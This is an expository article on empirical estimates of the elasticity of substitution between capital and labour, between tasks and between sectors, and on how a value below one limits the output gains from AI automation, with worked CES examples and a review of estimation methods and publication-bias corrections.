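# Empirical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between tasks and between sectors

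## What the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production, or one product, can replace another. It is usually written σ (sigma) and gives the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose machine services become one percent cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using half a percent more machine services per hour of labour, σ between machines and labour is 0.5. If they use two percent more, it is 2.

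Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ between them is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. "Gross" distinguishes this from a wider sense of "complements", in which more of one input raises the marginal product of the other, meaning the output that one extra unit of the other adds. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, also uses the wider sense, in which capital and labour would be complements even if σ were 2. From here on, "complements" always means σ below one.

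Forecasts about artificial intelligence depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, because machines are getting cheaper at some kinds of work much faster than at others. If σ between the two kinds of work is below one, the slow work that people still do limits how much the cheap machines can add to output.

John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, σ, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to study how a change in the supply of capital or labour alters the division of national income. Joan Robinson reached it independently in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Hicks defined σ using derivatives of the production function, a formula that contemporaries found hard to interpret. Robinson defined it as the response of the ratio of inputs to the ratio of their prices. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) explain in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*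 that the two definitions agree when there are only two inputs, doubling both doubles output, and markets are perfectly competitive. Chirinko (2008) remarks in *σ* that Robinson's definition, rather than Hicks's, lasted.

For decades afterwards most economists used the Cobb–Douglas production function, which fixes σ between capital and labour at exactly one and so keeps their shares of income constant. That fit the national figures of many rich countries but not individual industries, where the shares moved. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which σ can take any value from zero upwards. Jeff Biddle, who traces the collaboration through archives in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), treats the function as a discovery that several people made at about the same time.

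### The CES function and income shares

With capital K and labour L as the two inputs, the function is

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, A and B measure how productive each input is, and ρ governs substitution. The conversion is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of −1 means σ = 0.5 and a ρ of 0.5 means σ = 2. At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down and Cobb–Douglas takes its place. (Some texts put a minus sign in front of ρ in the function, and then σ = 1/(1+ρ). It is worth checking which convention an author uses before comparing values of ρ.)

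At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so price changes don't alter the mix. As σ approaches infinity, the inputs become interchangeable, and buyers take only the cheaper one.

The link from σ to income shares takes two steps. A firm that minimises its costs adjusts its inputs until the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. Economists call this the first-order condition. Let r be the price of a unit of capital services and w the wage. Applied to the CES function, the condition gives

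K/L = (A/B)^(σ−1) × (r/w)^(−σ)

Multiplying both sides by r/w turns the ratio of quantities into a ratio of incomes:

rK/wL = (A/B)^(σ−1) × (r/w)^(1−σ)

With technology unchanged, relative income shares are proportional to the price ratio raised to the power 1−σ. When machines become cheaper, a firm spends less on the ones it already uses, but it also uses more of them. The first effect is larger when σ is below one, so the machines' share of income falls, and the second is larger when σ is above one, so their share rises.

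Take an economy in which machines and labour each receive half of all income, and let the relative price of machine services halve.

| σ between machines and labour | Machine services per hour of labour, multiplied by | Machine income relative to labour income | Machine share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
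| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 67% |

Firms use more machines in every row except the first, so growing use of a technology is not evidence that σ is above one. The share moves in opposite directions in the rows where σ is below one and those where it is above one.

The result also depends on whether the exercise starts from a change in price or a change in quantity. For a change in quantity, relative income is proportional to K/L raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. At σ = 0.5, doubling the machines per worker reduces the machine share from a half to a third, which is below the 41% in the table. The drop is bigger because, at that elasticity, the relative price has to fall to a quarter of its original level before firms will use twice as many machines per worker.

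The effect of small differences in σ grows as prices keep falling. After ten halvings, the machine share in this example would be about 3% with σ at 0.5 and 99.9% with σ at 2. These figures depend on the CES function's assumption that a value of σ measured at one mix of inputs holds at every other mix, including mixes that no economy has yet had. Trammell and Korinek point out that the true elasticity between capital and labour may depend on which of the two is abundant, and may drift over time for other reasons.

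### Capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting change

A and B in the function represent two kinds of technical progress. Capital-augmenting progress raises A, and labour-augmenting progress raises B. Because these terms enter the function only as the products AK and BL, doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling capital, and doubling B has the same effect as doubling the number of workers.

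When one input becomes more productive, σ determines whether its share of income rises or falls. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) derives formulas for the effects on wages and income shares, holding the quantities of capital and labour fixed. Suppose that σ between capital and labour is 0.5 and that capital receives 40% of income. A one percent rise in A, the productivity of capital, then raises wages by 0.8% and labour's income share by 0.4% (from 60% to about 60.2%). A one percent rise in B, the productivity of labour, raises wages by only 0.2% and lowers labour's share by 0.4%. Labour's share falls because the rise in B makes effective labour more plentiful, and when σ is below one, the input that becomes more plentiful receives a smaller share of income. With σ above one, both effects on the shares reverse.

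In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask whether a better computer augments capital, like having two old computers, or augments labour, like giving its user more hours in the day. They find no obvious answer within the two-input function. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation is neither kind of change. They describe production as a list of tasks, units of work that people or machines can do, and define automation as an increase in the number of tasks that machines can do. This changes the relative weight of capital and labour in the production function itself, and in their model it always lowers labour's share, whatever the value of σ.

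A falling labour share does not by itself show whether σ is above or below one. It would point to a σ above one if all technical change were capital-augmenting, but if machines are also taking over tasks, labour's share can fall even with σ well below one.

The measured augmentation terms can mislead in a similar way. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3% a year while capital-augmenting productivity shrank by 1.0% a year, even though machines did not get worse. They explain that automation spread the available capital over more tasks, leaving less for each, and concentrated labour on fewer tasks. When tasks are complements, much of the benefit of automation therefore appears in the figures as growth in labour-augmenting productivity.

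### Three elasticities with one symbol

With two inputs, there is only one σ. A real economy has thousands of inputs, so σ depends on which pair one picks and what one holds fixed. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, gives three formulas for the case of many inputs. A pair can count as substitutes under one of these formulas but not under another. Arguments about AI and growth mostly involve three kinds of pair.

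Capital and labour are the pair of inputs that economists have studied longest and most. Economists estimate σ from data on how much of each a firm, an industry or a country uses and what it pays for them, regressing one on the other. Chirinko judges that the weight of the evidence favours a value between 0.40 and 0.60. Knoblach and Stöckl find a range of 0.40 to 0.70 for the United States as a whole. These studies usually count everything from warehouses to servers as capital. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such an aggregate is too broad to be informative about AI, and that the figure for a whole economy can differ a good deal from the figure for a firm.

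The task elasticity is σ between different tasks, such as drafting a contract and arguing a case in court. It does not measure whether a machine can replace a person within one task. Both task models above assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes in any task machines can do, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves may still be strong complements, so the claims "AI will substitute for lawyers" and "legal tasks are complements" may both be right.

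The relationship between the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the elasticity between capital and labour depends on whether the set of automated tasks can change. When machines become cheaper, firms can use more of them in tasks that are already automated, and they can also automate more tasks. The task elasticity governs the first response. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main case, technology limits which tasks machines can do, and machines are strictly cheaper than labour in those tasks. A small price change therefore doesn't affect which tasks are automated, and the two elasticities are equal. Jones and Tonetti let the set of automated tasks change, which makes the elasticity between capital and labour larger than the elasticity between tasks.

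The elasticity of substitution between tasks can differ widely from σ, the elasticity between capital and labour. Knoblach and Stöckl describe a model by Nakamura and Nakamura in which the task elasticity is 1 and σ is 1 + 1/γ, where γ measures how quickly machines lose their advantage as they move into less suitable tasks. If γ is 1, σ is 2.

There is little direct evidence on substitution between tasks. National accounts record payments to capital and labour but not the price or quantity of "drafting", so researchers use data on occupations and wages, or infer the elasticity indirectly. Jones and Tonetti do the latter, assuming a task elasticity of 0.3 on the ground that the capital–labour estimates set an upper limit for it. They also note that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing became far cheaper and more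 abundant. By the share rule, a σ below one between computers and other inputs would produce such a fall. The upper limit leaves a wide range of possible values. If σ between capital and labour is 0.5, their framework rules out a task elasticity of 0.8 but cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.4. If σ between capital and labour were above one, the task elasticity could be above or below one.

The third elasticity measures how households shift their purchases between goods, or between the output of whole sectors, when relative prices change. Researchers estimate it from spending and prices by sector. Matthew Barnett, in a newsletter essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts farming, which shrank to 1–2% of American output as machines made it productive, with British textiles, which grew in importance after the power loom. Under the share rule, food would have a σ below one and textiles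 a σ above one. However, some of farming's decline reflects rising income rather than substitution, because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they grow richer, even at unchanged prices. Trammell and Korinek's definition of σ excludes this effect, since it assumes that richer households buy the same mix of goods as poorer ones.

Consumer demand also affects the capital–labour σ. If wages rise, labour-intensive goods become more expensive, households buy fewer of them, and the economy uses less labour per unit of capital even if no firm changes its methods. The trade economist Ronald Jones showed in 1965 that, with two sectors, the economy-wide σ between capital and labour is a weighted average of the σ inside each sector and the σ between the two goods in demand. For example, if both sectors have a σ of 0.5, the two goods have a σ of 1 and demand has a weight of 0.2, the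 economy-wide σ is 0.6. A σ estimated from national totals therefore reflects consumer tastes as well as technology, unlike one estimated inside a factory.

Researchers still apply values estimated for one pair to another, mostly because the pair they care about has no data. Barnett wanted σ between work that people can do remotely and work that they cannot. He used two proxies: skilled and unskilled labour, where a survey of published estimates suggested a value near 4, and food and other goods, where economists often assume about 0.5. The first is substitution between kinds of worker and the second is between things to buy, and their values fall on opposite sides of 1.

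## Why a value below one implies bottlenecks

Suppose machines become extremely good at some tasks and no better at the rest. If σ between tasks is one or higher, output can grow without limit, because enough of the improved tasks makes up for a shortage of the others. If σ is below one, output has a ceiling that depends on the tasks that have not improved. Economists call these bottleneck tasks, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls them "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, connects the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

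### The gain from making some tasks free

Jones and Tonetti derive the height of the ceiling from the CES function. Sort all tasks into two groups, and let X be the output of the tasks that machines are about to take over and Z the output of the rest. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^ρ = aX^ρ + bZ^ρ

where a and b are fixed weights for the importance of each group, and ρ = (σ−1)/σ, as before, is negative when σ is below one.

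Nobody can observe a and b, but income shares contain the same information. In competitive markets each group of tasks earns its marginal product, so the first group's share of income, s, equals aX^ρ/Y^ρ. The second group receives what is left:

1 − s = bZ^ρ/Y^ρ

Now let X grow without limit while Z stays the same. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ shrinks to zero, and only bZ^ρ remains on the right of the first equation. The second equation gives its value, (1−s)Y^ρ. Taking the root, the new level of output relative to the old one is

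Y(new)/Y(old) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Earlier versions of this result used the fraction of tasks that machines take over, which is hard to observe. An income share can come directly from the national accounts.

| σ between tasks | Exponent σ/(1−σ) | Output multiplied by, if s = 2% | Output multiplied by, if s = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
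| 0.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7.4 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| 1 | infinite | no limit | no limit |

Software accounts for roughly 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.3 a free and unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 0.9%. The last column is Jones and Tonetti's rough proxy for all cognitive work. Labour receives two-thirds of income, and they assume that half of that, or a third of all income, pays for tasks someone could do remotely with a computer. Unlimited productivity in those tasks would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist repeats the 19% but describes the automated part as 50% of economic inputs, a share that would instead raise output by 35%.

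For a small income share s, the gain is close to s × σ/(1−σ), so it roughly equals s at σ = 0.5. The gain rises quickly as σ increases above 0.5, because 1−σ is in the denominator. At σ = 1, even a task with a tiny income share would be enough to make output infinite.

Infinite productivity is an extreme assumption, but when σ is low, a large finite increase has almost the same effect. With s at one-third and σ at 0.3, doubling the output of the cognitive tasks raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, close to the 19% gain from an infinite increase. At σ = 0.75, a tenfold increase raises total output by 80%, compared with 238% for an infinite one. So if σ is low, an economy gets most of the benefit early, and further progress in the same tasks adds very little.

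Computing is the usual historical example. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix the computer should invert. This comparison doesn't rule out a σ of one, however. At σ = 1, multiplying one group's output by k multiplies total output by k^s, where s is the group's share of income. If computing had a 4% share, a 100-million-fold increase would only have doubled output, and American output per person more than doubled over that period. The fall in computers' income share since 2000 is better evidence for a σ below one.

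### What happens if displaced workers move

The formula holds Z fixed, so in it a programmer whose tasks are automated produces nothing afterwards, and nobody retrains for other work, for example as an electrician. Holding Z fixed matters much more than assuming infinite productivity.

Suppose an economy consists of equally important tasks, each done by the same number of workers. Machines with unlimited productivity then take over 95% of the tasks. Since the tasks earn equal incomes, s is 95% and 1/(1−s) is 20. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6, if no workers change tasks. If all the workers move to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks has 20 times as many people as before, which multiplies output by another 20, to about 72 times the original level. In general, moving all the workers adds one to the exponent, raising it from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

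| Share of tasks automated, starting from none (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplied by, if workers stay | Output multiplied by, if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

Workers would have a very strong incentive to move into the remaining tasks. If nobody moved, the 5% of workers already there would collect all the income, and each would earn 72 times the old wage. That wage would not fall as others joined them, because the automated tasks cost nothing and output is proportional to the labour in the remaining tasks.

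Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may go on doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The 72-fold figure assumes that a former accountant would be as good at these jobs as the people who already do them, and that the twentieth electrician on a job adds as much as the first. Because these assumptions may not hold, the figure is best read as an upper limit for this hypothetical economy. If no one could move to different work, the figure would be 3.6.

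The same correction applies to the 19% gain from cognitive automation, but it is smaller because capital already does part of the work. Suppose that capital earns a third of income and stays in its present tasks, and that cognitive and other workers earn the same wages, so that half of all workers are displaced. If they all move to the remaining human tasks, they double the labour there, and total output rises by 48% instead of 19%. It doesn't rise further because the tasks that existing capital performs have become a bottleneck too.

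### Growth at the pace of the slowest tasks

All of these gains happen once. Sustained growth requires continued improvement, and with σ below one, progress in the fastest tasks adds less to total growth each year. Suppose two groups of tasks each start with half of income, the output of one grows by 10% a year and that of the other by 1%, and σ between them is 0.5. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by income shares, so it starts at 5.5%. But the fast group's share of income falls as its output becomes abundant. Total growth therefore falls to about 3.6% after ten years, 1.9% after 25 and 1.1% after 50, even though each group's output keeps growing at its original rate.

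When inputs are strong complements, output growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of income converges to one. Trammell and Korinek call this general result the "Baumol condition", after William Baumol. In 1967 he described how sectors with slow productivity growth can take up a rising share of the economy, an effect known as the cost disease.

The model that most later work on AI and bottlenecks builds on comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They combine Baumol's effect with automation. Machines perform a fraction β of all tasks and people perform the rest, and one unit of either capital or labour produces one unit of a task. Firms spread capital K evenly over the automated tasks and labour L evenly over the others, which gives

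Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A now stands for technology that raises the productivity of everything at once.

An increase in β raises capital's share of income because machines earn the income from more tasks. When σ is below one, an increase in K relative to L lowers that share. Automation raises output only if there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. Otherwise, it shifts work from plentiful labour to scarce machines.

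If β stops rising and A is constant, the economy ends up in the situation Baumol described. As capital accumulates, the automated tasks become more plentiful, and output per person approaches a ceiling set by the labour tasks. If people slowly get better at those tasks, growth settles at the rate of their improvement.

### How steady automation sustains growth

Growth can continue if machines keep taking over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider the case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The same number of workers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as multiplying the workforce by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)), the expression behind the 72-fold gain above. Because 1−β shrinks at a constant percentage rate, effective labour grows at a constant percentage rate, equal to the automation rate divided by 1−σ.

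In the simulation, effective labour grows by 2% a year. At σ = 0.3, this would require machines to automate 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year, leaving people with about a quarter of all tasks after a century and about 6% after two. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at around one-third. Labour keeps the other two-thirds even as its share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because the tasks it still does are essential and expensive.

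Machines in this simulation never get better at tasks they already perform, so all the growth comes from extending machines to new tasks and building more of them. Once technology also improves, steady growth becomes a special case. In a second simulation, the technology level A rises by 2% a year, automation proceeds at the speed that keeps capital's share constant, and growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough about how automation happens to predict whether its effect on capital's share will exceed that of capital accumulation.

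They model research the same way, as a set of tasks with σ below one. In their standard case, a one-time automation of some research tasks raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year raises growth permanently, even with a fixed number of researchers, because each researcher has fewer kinds of work to do.

### What full automation changes

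When β reaches one, the labour term disappears and output becomes Y = AK. Economists call this an "AK" economy. Doubling the machines doubles output, part of which pays for more machines, and no scarce human input slows the cycle. With constant technology, the growth rate is the investment rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. An economy that invests 20% of output, loses 5% of its capital a year and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital grows at 3%. If output per unit of capital doubles to 0.8, growth rises to 11%. Each improvement in technology therefore permanently raises the growth rate, not just the level of output as in the bottleneck economy, so growth keeps accelerating if technology keeps improving.

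Aghion and colleagues also show that output in their model becomes infinite within a finite time if machines do all of the research and existing ideas make new ones sufficiently easier to find. With σ below one, machines must do all of the work for this to happen, whereas with σ equal to one, a large enough share can be sufficient.

Automating all tasks therefore has a very different long-run effect from automating nearly all of them. If 5% of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, but it can explode if machines take over those tasks too. Jones and Tonetti consider an intermediate case, in which machines eventually take over any given task but some tasks always remain for people. They find examples that lead to explosive growth and others in which growth stays finite.

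Full automation removes only the limit imposed by labour. Aghion and colleagues point out that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits further gains. If energy conversion is essential and physics prevents large improvements, energy conversion can hold back growth even in an economy with no human workers. They suggest that the hardest constraints on a superintelligence may come from such natural laws. Conversable Economist adds further constraints, including land, natural resources, and the time that organisations and governments need to adapt.

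### Gains can be large, and σ does not set the pace

When the task elasticity is below one, output stays finite if machines do only some of the tasks, but the gain can still be large. With a σ of 0.75, the gain from cognitive automation is 238% rather than 19%. Even at 0.3, automating 99% of tasks multiplies output by 720 if workers can move. Jones argues that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. That fits the column of the second table in which workers stay put, but in the column where they move, automating half of the tasks already multiplies output by 2.7.

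The calculation also assumes that AI does not raise productivity in the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions this because firms have a strong incentive to direct research at their bottlenecks, and because people often use AI jointly with their own labour, which could make them more productive at the bottleneck tasks. Once productivity in the automated tasks is infinite, total output is proportional to the output of the remaining tasks. Making the remaining two-thirds of the economy 20% more productive therefore raises the total gain from 19% to 43%, which adds more than infinite productivity in cognitive work did on its own.

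σ also does not determine how quickly β rises. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in every run of their growth model, and growth either rises slowly over half a century or explodes, depending on how fast they assume machines improve. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to them, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to timing. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, that is correct for the limit that labour imposes. But Bayesian Investor also expects other weak links, such as energy, to restrain growth after 2030, and how tightly energy would restrain it depends on σ between energy and everything else.

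## Estimating substitution between capital and labour

Nobody can observe σ between capital and labour directly, so economists infer it from data on quantities and prices. Most start from the first-order condition, which becomes a straight line in logarithms:

log(K/L) = σ log(w/r) + (σ−1) log(A/B)

If researchers regress the log of capital per worker on the log of wages relative to the price of capital services, the slope is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Capital per worker also depends on the productivity of capital relative to that of labour, which no statistical office measures, so researchers have to make an assumption about it or leave it in the error term.

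### The methods and their data

The condition also holds for each input separately. With w and r now measured relative to the price of output, and leaving out constants,

log(Y/L) = σ log w + (1−σ) log B

log(Y/K) = σ log r + (1−σ) log A

Arrow and his co-authors proposed estimating σ from first-order conditions when they popularised the CES function in 1961. The condition for labour needs only data on output, employment and wages. The condition for capital needs the capital stock and its price, which are both harder to measure. The two conditions should give the same σ but rarely do. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 published estimates and found that those from the capital condition average about 0.5 and those from the labour condition about 1.1.

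Another method fits the production function itself, which requires data on output and both inputs but not on prices. Because the CES function is non-linear in σ, many researchers use an approximation that Jan Kmenta published in 1967. It expands the function around σ = 1 and recovers σ from the coefficient on the square of log capital per worker. A coefficient of zero implies σ = 1, so data too noisy to show curvature look like evidence for Cobb–Douglas. Other things equal, linear approximations of this kind give estimates of σ about 0.24 higher than those from the capital condition.

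The most demanding method uses every series mentioned so far to estimate the production function and both first-order conditions together, restricting σ to be the same in all three equations. Researchers usually "normalise" the function first by expressing output and inputs relative to a base year or the sample average, and fixing capital's income share at its observed value at that point. Changing σ then alters only the function's curvature around that point. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested the method on artificial data with a known σ and found that it outperformed single-equation estimation, especially with normalisation.

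Each method also has to allow for the time firms take to adjust. A firm can't replace its machines within a year of a wage increase, so annual changes understate the eventual response. Gechert and colleagues find that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower. Some researchers average the data over several years or estimate a long-run relationship between the levels of the variables, but 70% of the published estimates come from studies that describe σ as long-run without adjusting the equation to estimate a long-run value.

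### Errors in the cost of capital

Most firms own their machines, so there is usually no rental price to record. Researchers construct one from the price of new equipment, the interest rate, depreciation and taxes, and each component can be wrong. An error of the same percentage every year does not bias the estimate of σ, because it only shifts the intercept. Random errors bias the estimate towards zero. If σ is really 0.6 and a quarter of the variation in the measured price ratio is random error, the regression gives 0.45.

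The bias can also go the other way. National accounts record total capital income, and dividing it by the capital stock gives a price of capital. If the measured stock is 10% too high, the calculated price is about 9% too low. The error therefore creates a false relationship between low prices and heavy use of capital, with a slope of one. With the same amount of noise as before, the estimate is a weighted average of 0.6 and one, which is 0.7.

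Errors that grow over time are harder to deal with, because they look like technical change. For example, equipment wears out faster than buildings, so the average depreciation rate has risen as equipment has become a larger share of the capital stock. A price series that assumes a constant depreciation rate would miss this increase.

### One series, two elasticities

The main problem is separating σ from the direction of technical change, which better measurement would not solve. In 1978 Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed that both cannot be inferred from data on inputs, output and prices if one assumes only constant returns to scale and that inputs are paid their marginal products. Ryuzo Sato had published a similar result in 1977. In the first equation above, a rise in capital per worker may come from a response to prices or from a change in A/B, and how much comes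 from each depends on σ.

Take an invented economy with a constant workforce of 100, observed ten years apart:

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Output | 100 | 126 | 160 |
| Capital's share of income | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| If σ = 0.5: productivity of capital, A | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| If σ = 0.5: productivity of labour, B | 100 | 137 | 192 |
| If σ = 2: productivity of capital, A | 100 | 114 | 125 |
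| If σ = 2: productivity of labour, B | 100 | 106 | 111 |

The first three rows are the data. The others follow from the CES function, in which capital's income share equals (AK/Y)^ρ. For any σ except 1, we can solve this for A and the corresponding expression for labour for B. Both versions reproduce output and income shares exactly in every year. In one, machines and workers are complements, labour has become nearly twice as productive and capital has become less productive. In the other, they are substitutes and both have become modestly more productive. A third economist, who assumes that A and B always grow at the same rate, would estimate σ at about 2.4 from the change in relative prices between the first and last years.

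Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, calculates that in American private industry from 1987 to 2021, capital grew 1.7% a year faster than labour, while wages grew only 0.9% a year faster than the price of capital services. If σ is 0.5, these figures imply that capital's productivity fell by about 0.9% a year. The elasticity would have to exceed 1.38, or 1.72 in the years after 2004, for neither input to have become less productive. This is a reason to believe in a high σ for someone who finds declining capital productivity absurd, but a weak one for anyone who accepts the task models, in which automation produces such a measured decline when tasks are complements.

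### What the usual remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to assume that technical change is neutral, raising A and B equally, which makes the last term of the equation a constant. But if capital per worker rises steadily while income shares stay the same, as they roughly did in many countries, relative prices must move by exactly as much as relative quantities, and the slope is one whatever the true σ. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman note in *Production technology estimates and balanced growth* that Pol Antràs gave this explanation for Ernst Berndt's much-cited 1976 estimate of about one for American manufacturing. Later studies that allowed A and B to grow at different rates found 0.5 to 0.9, according to *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval.

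Other researchers assume that only labour becomes more productive. The invented economy contradicts this, because output per unit of capital falls by a fifth while the price of capital services hardly moves. In real data the contradiction can be less obvious, and the regression fits the data by changing the estimate of σ. León-Ledesma and colleagues show that the estimate is then generally too high if the true σ is below one, and too low if it is above one.

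Comparing countries or industries at one point in time avoids trends, but it requires that workers are not also unusually productive where wages are high. This is hard to believe across countries. If labour's productivity B rises in proportion to wages, the labour condition gives a slope of σ + (1−σ) = 1, whatever the value of σ. The same happens over time when wages and B grow together, which may be one reason the labour condition gives such high estimates.

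A more flexible remedy lets A and B grow at different rates but requires each to follow a smooth path, such as constant percentage growth. Departures from that path then help to identify σ. In the invented economy, constant growth would put A and B in year 10 at the geometric mean of their first and last values. The values implied by a σ of 0.5 differ from those means by at most 0.8%, and those implied by a σ of 2 differ by at most 1.9%. An economist who trusted the assumption of constant growth would prefer 0.5, based on a difference of about one percentage point in one year. Real studies have many more observations but rely on the same kind of evidence.

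Gechert, Havránek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, an earlier version of their survey, credit normalisation with overcoming the 1978 result. Normalisation can't do this alone, because the invented series is already in indexed form and fits both elasticities. Overcoming the result also depends heavily on assuming that productivity follows a smooth path. León-Ledesma and colleagues applied the full system to American data for 1952–2009 and found a σ well below one, along with some growth in capital's productivity. Young objects that productivity in American industries wanders, with each year's level the starting point for the next, rather than returning to a smooth trend after a disturbance. If so, a method that treats departures from trend as temporary uses the wrong model of the data.

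### From a mean of 0.9 to 0.5

Each assumption shifts the estimate of σ in its own direction. Gechert and colleagues gathered their 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies and recorded 71 characteristics of the studies and their methods, which makes it possible to examine how much the methods affect the results. The mean is 0.9 if each study has equal weight, which appears to support the Cobb–Douglas assumption that σ equals one. Three-quarters of the estimates lie between zero and one, 21% are above one and 4% are negative.

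Their first correction is for publication bias. A σ of zero or less makes little economic sense, so a researcher who gets one will suspect a mistake and try another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount raises no suspicion. Discarding implausible results may improve an individual study, but when everyone does it, the average of the literature is too high. The distortion is greatest among imprecise studies, whose estimates vary most.

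This selection can be measured because, without it, imprecise estimates should fall equally often above and below the true value, and their size should be unrelated to their standard errors. Gechert and colleagues regress the estimates on their standard errors and find a slope of 0.88, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.5 is on average 0.44 higher than a perfectly precise one would be. The intercept, which represents that perfectly precise estimate, is 0.49. Four methods that don't assume the bias grows linearly with the standard error give estimates between 0.43 and 0.55.

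The number of estimates also jumps at the usual threshold for statistical significance, with 30 just above it and nine just below. Gechert and colleagues report a further bias towards results consistent with Cobb–Douglas, but that test uses at most a dozen estimates, so it deserves little weight.

Part of the correlation between estimates and standard errors probably arises because some methods produce results that are both larger and less precise, rather than from publication bias. When Gechert and colleagues control for the characteristics of the studies, the slope falls from 0.88 to about 0.61, which is still large. As another check, they use only the part of each standard error that sample size predicts, because sample size should have little to do with the choice of method. The corrected mean then falls further, to 0.28, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.47. These checks make it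 hard to attribute the whole correlation to differences in method, but the size of the publication bias is less certain than the cluster of results around 0.5 suggests.

### From 0.5 to 0.3

The second correction removes comparisons between countries, and the third removes estimates that don't use the capital condition. To measure both effects, Gechert and colleagues regress the estimates on many combinations of study characteristics and average the results, giving more weight to combinations that fit well. Studies that compare industries produce estimates 0.19 lower than studies that compare countries or states. Using the labour condition instead of the capital condition raises the estimate by 0.28.

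These coefficients are larger than the effect on the mean because many studies already use the preferred methods. About 43% of the estimates compare industries, so moving the rest to that method would lower the mean by roughly 0.11. A third use the labour condition with wages, and switching them to the capital condition would lower the mean by another 0.09. Together, these changes would lower it from 0.5 to 0.3. Gechert and colleagues attribute at least half of the total fall, from 0.9 to 0.3, to publication bias.

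They then construct an imaginary study that follows best practice in every respect they can judge. It uses recent data and a large sample, estimates a normalised system, and appears in a leading journal with many citations. Their regressions predict that this study would also find 0.3. They alter one choice at a time to see how much the prediction depends on it:

| Imaginary study | Predicted σ between capital and labour | 95% confidence interval |
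|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Comparing countries instead of industries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| First-order conditions without the production function | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Short-run response | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |
| Output and capital net of depreciation | −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.25 |

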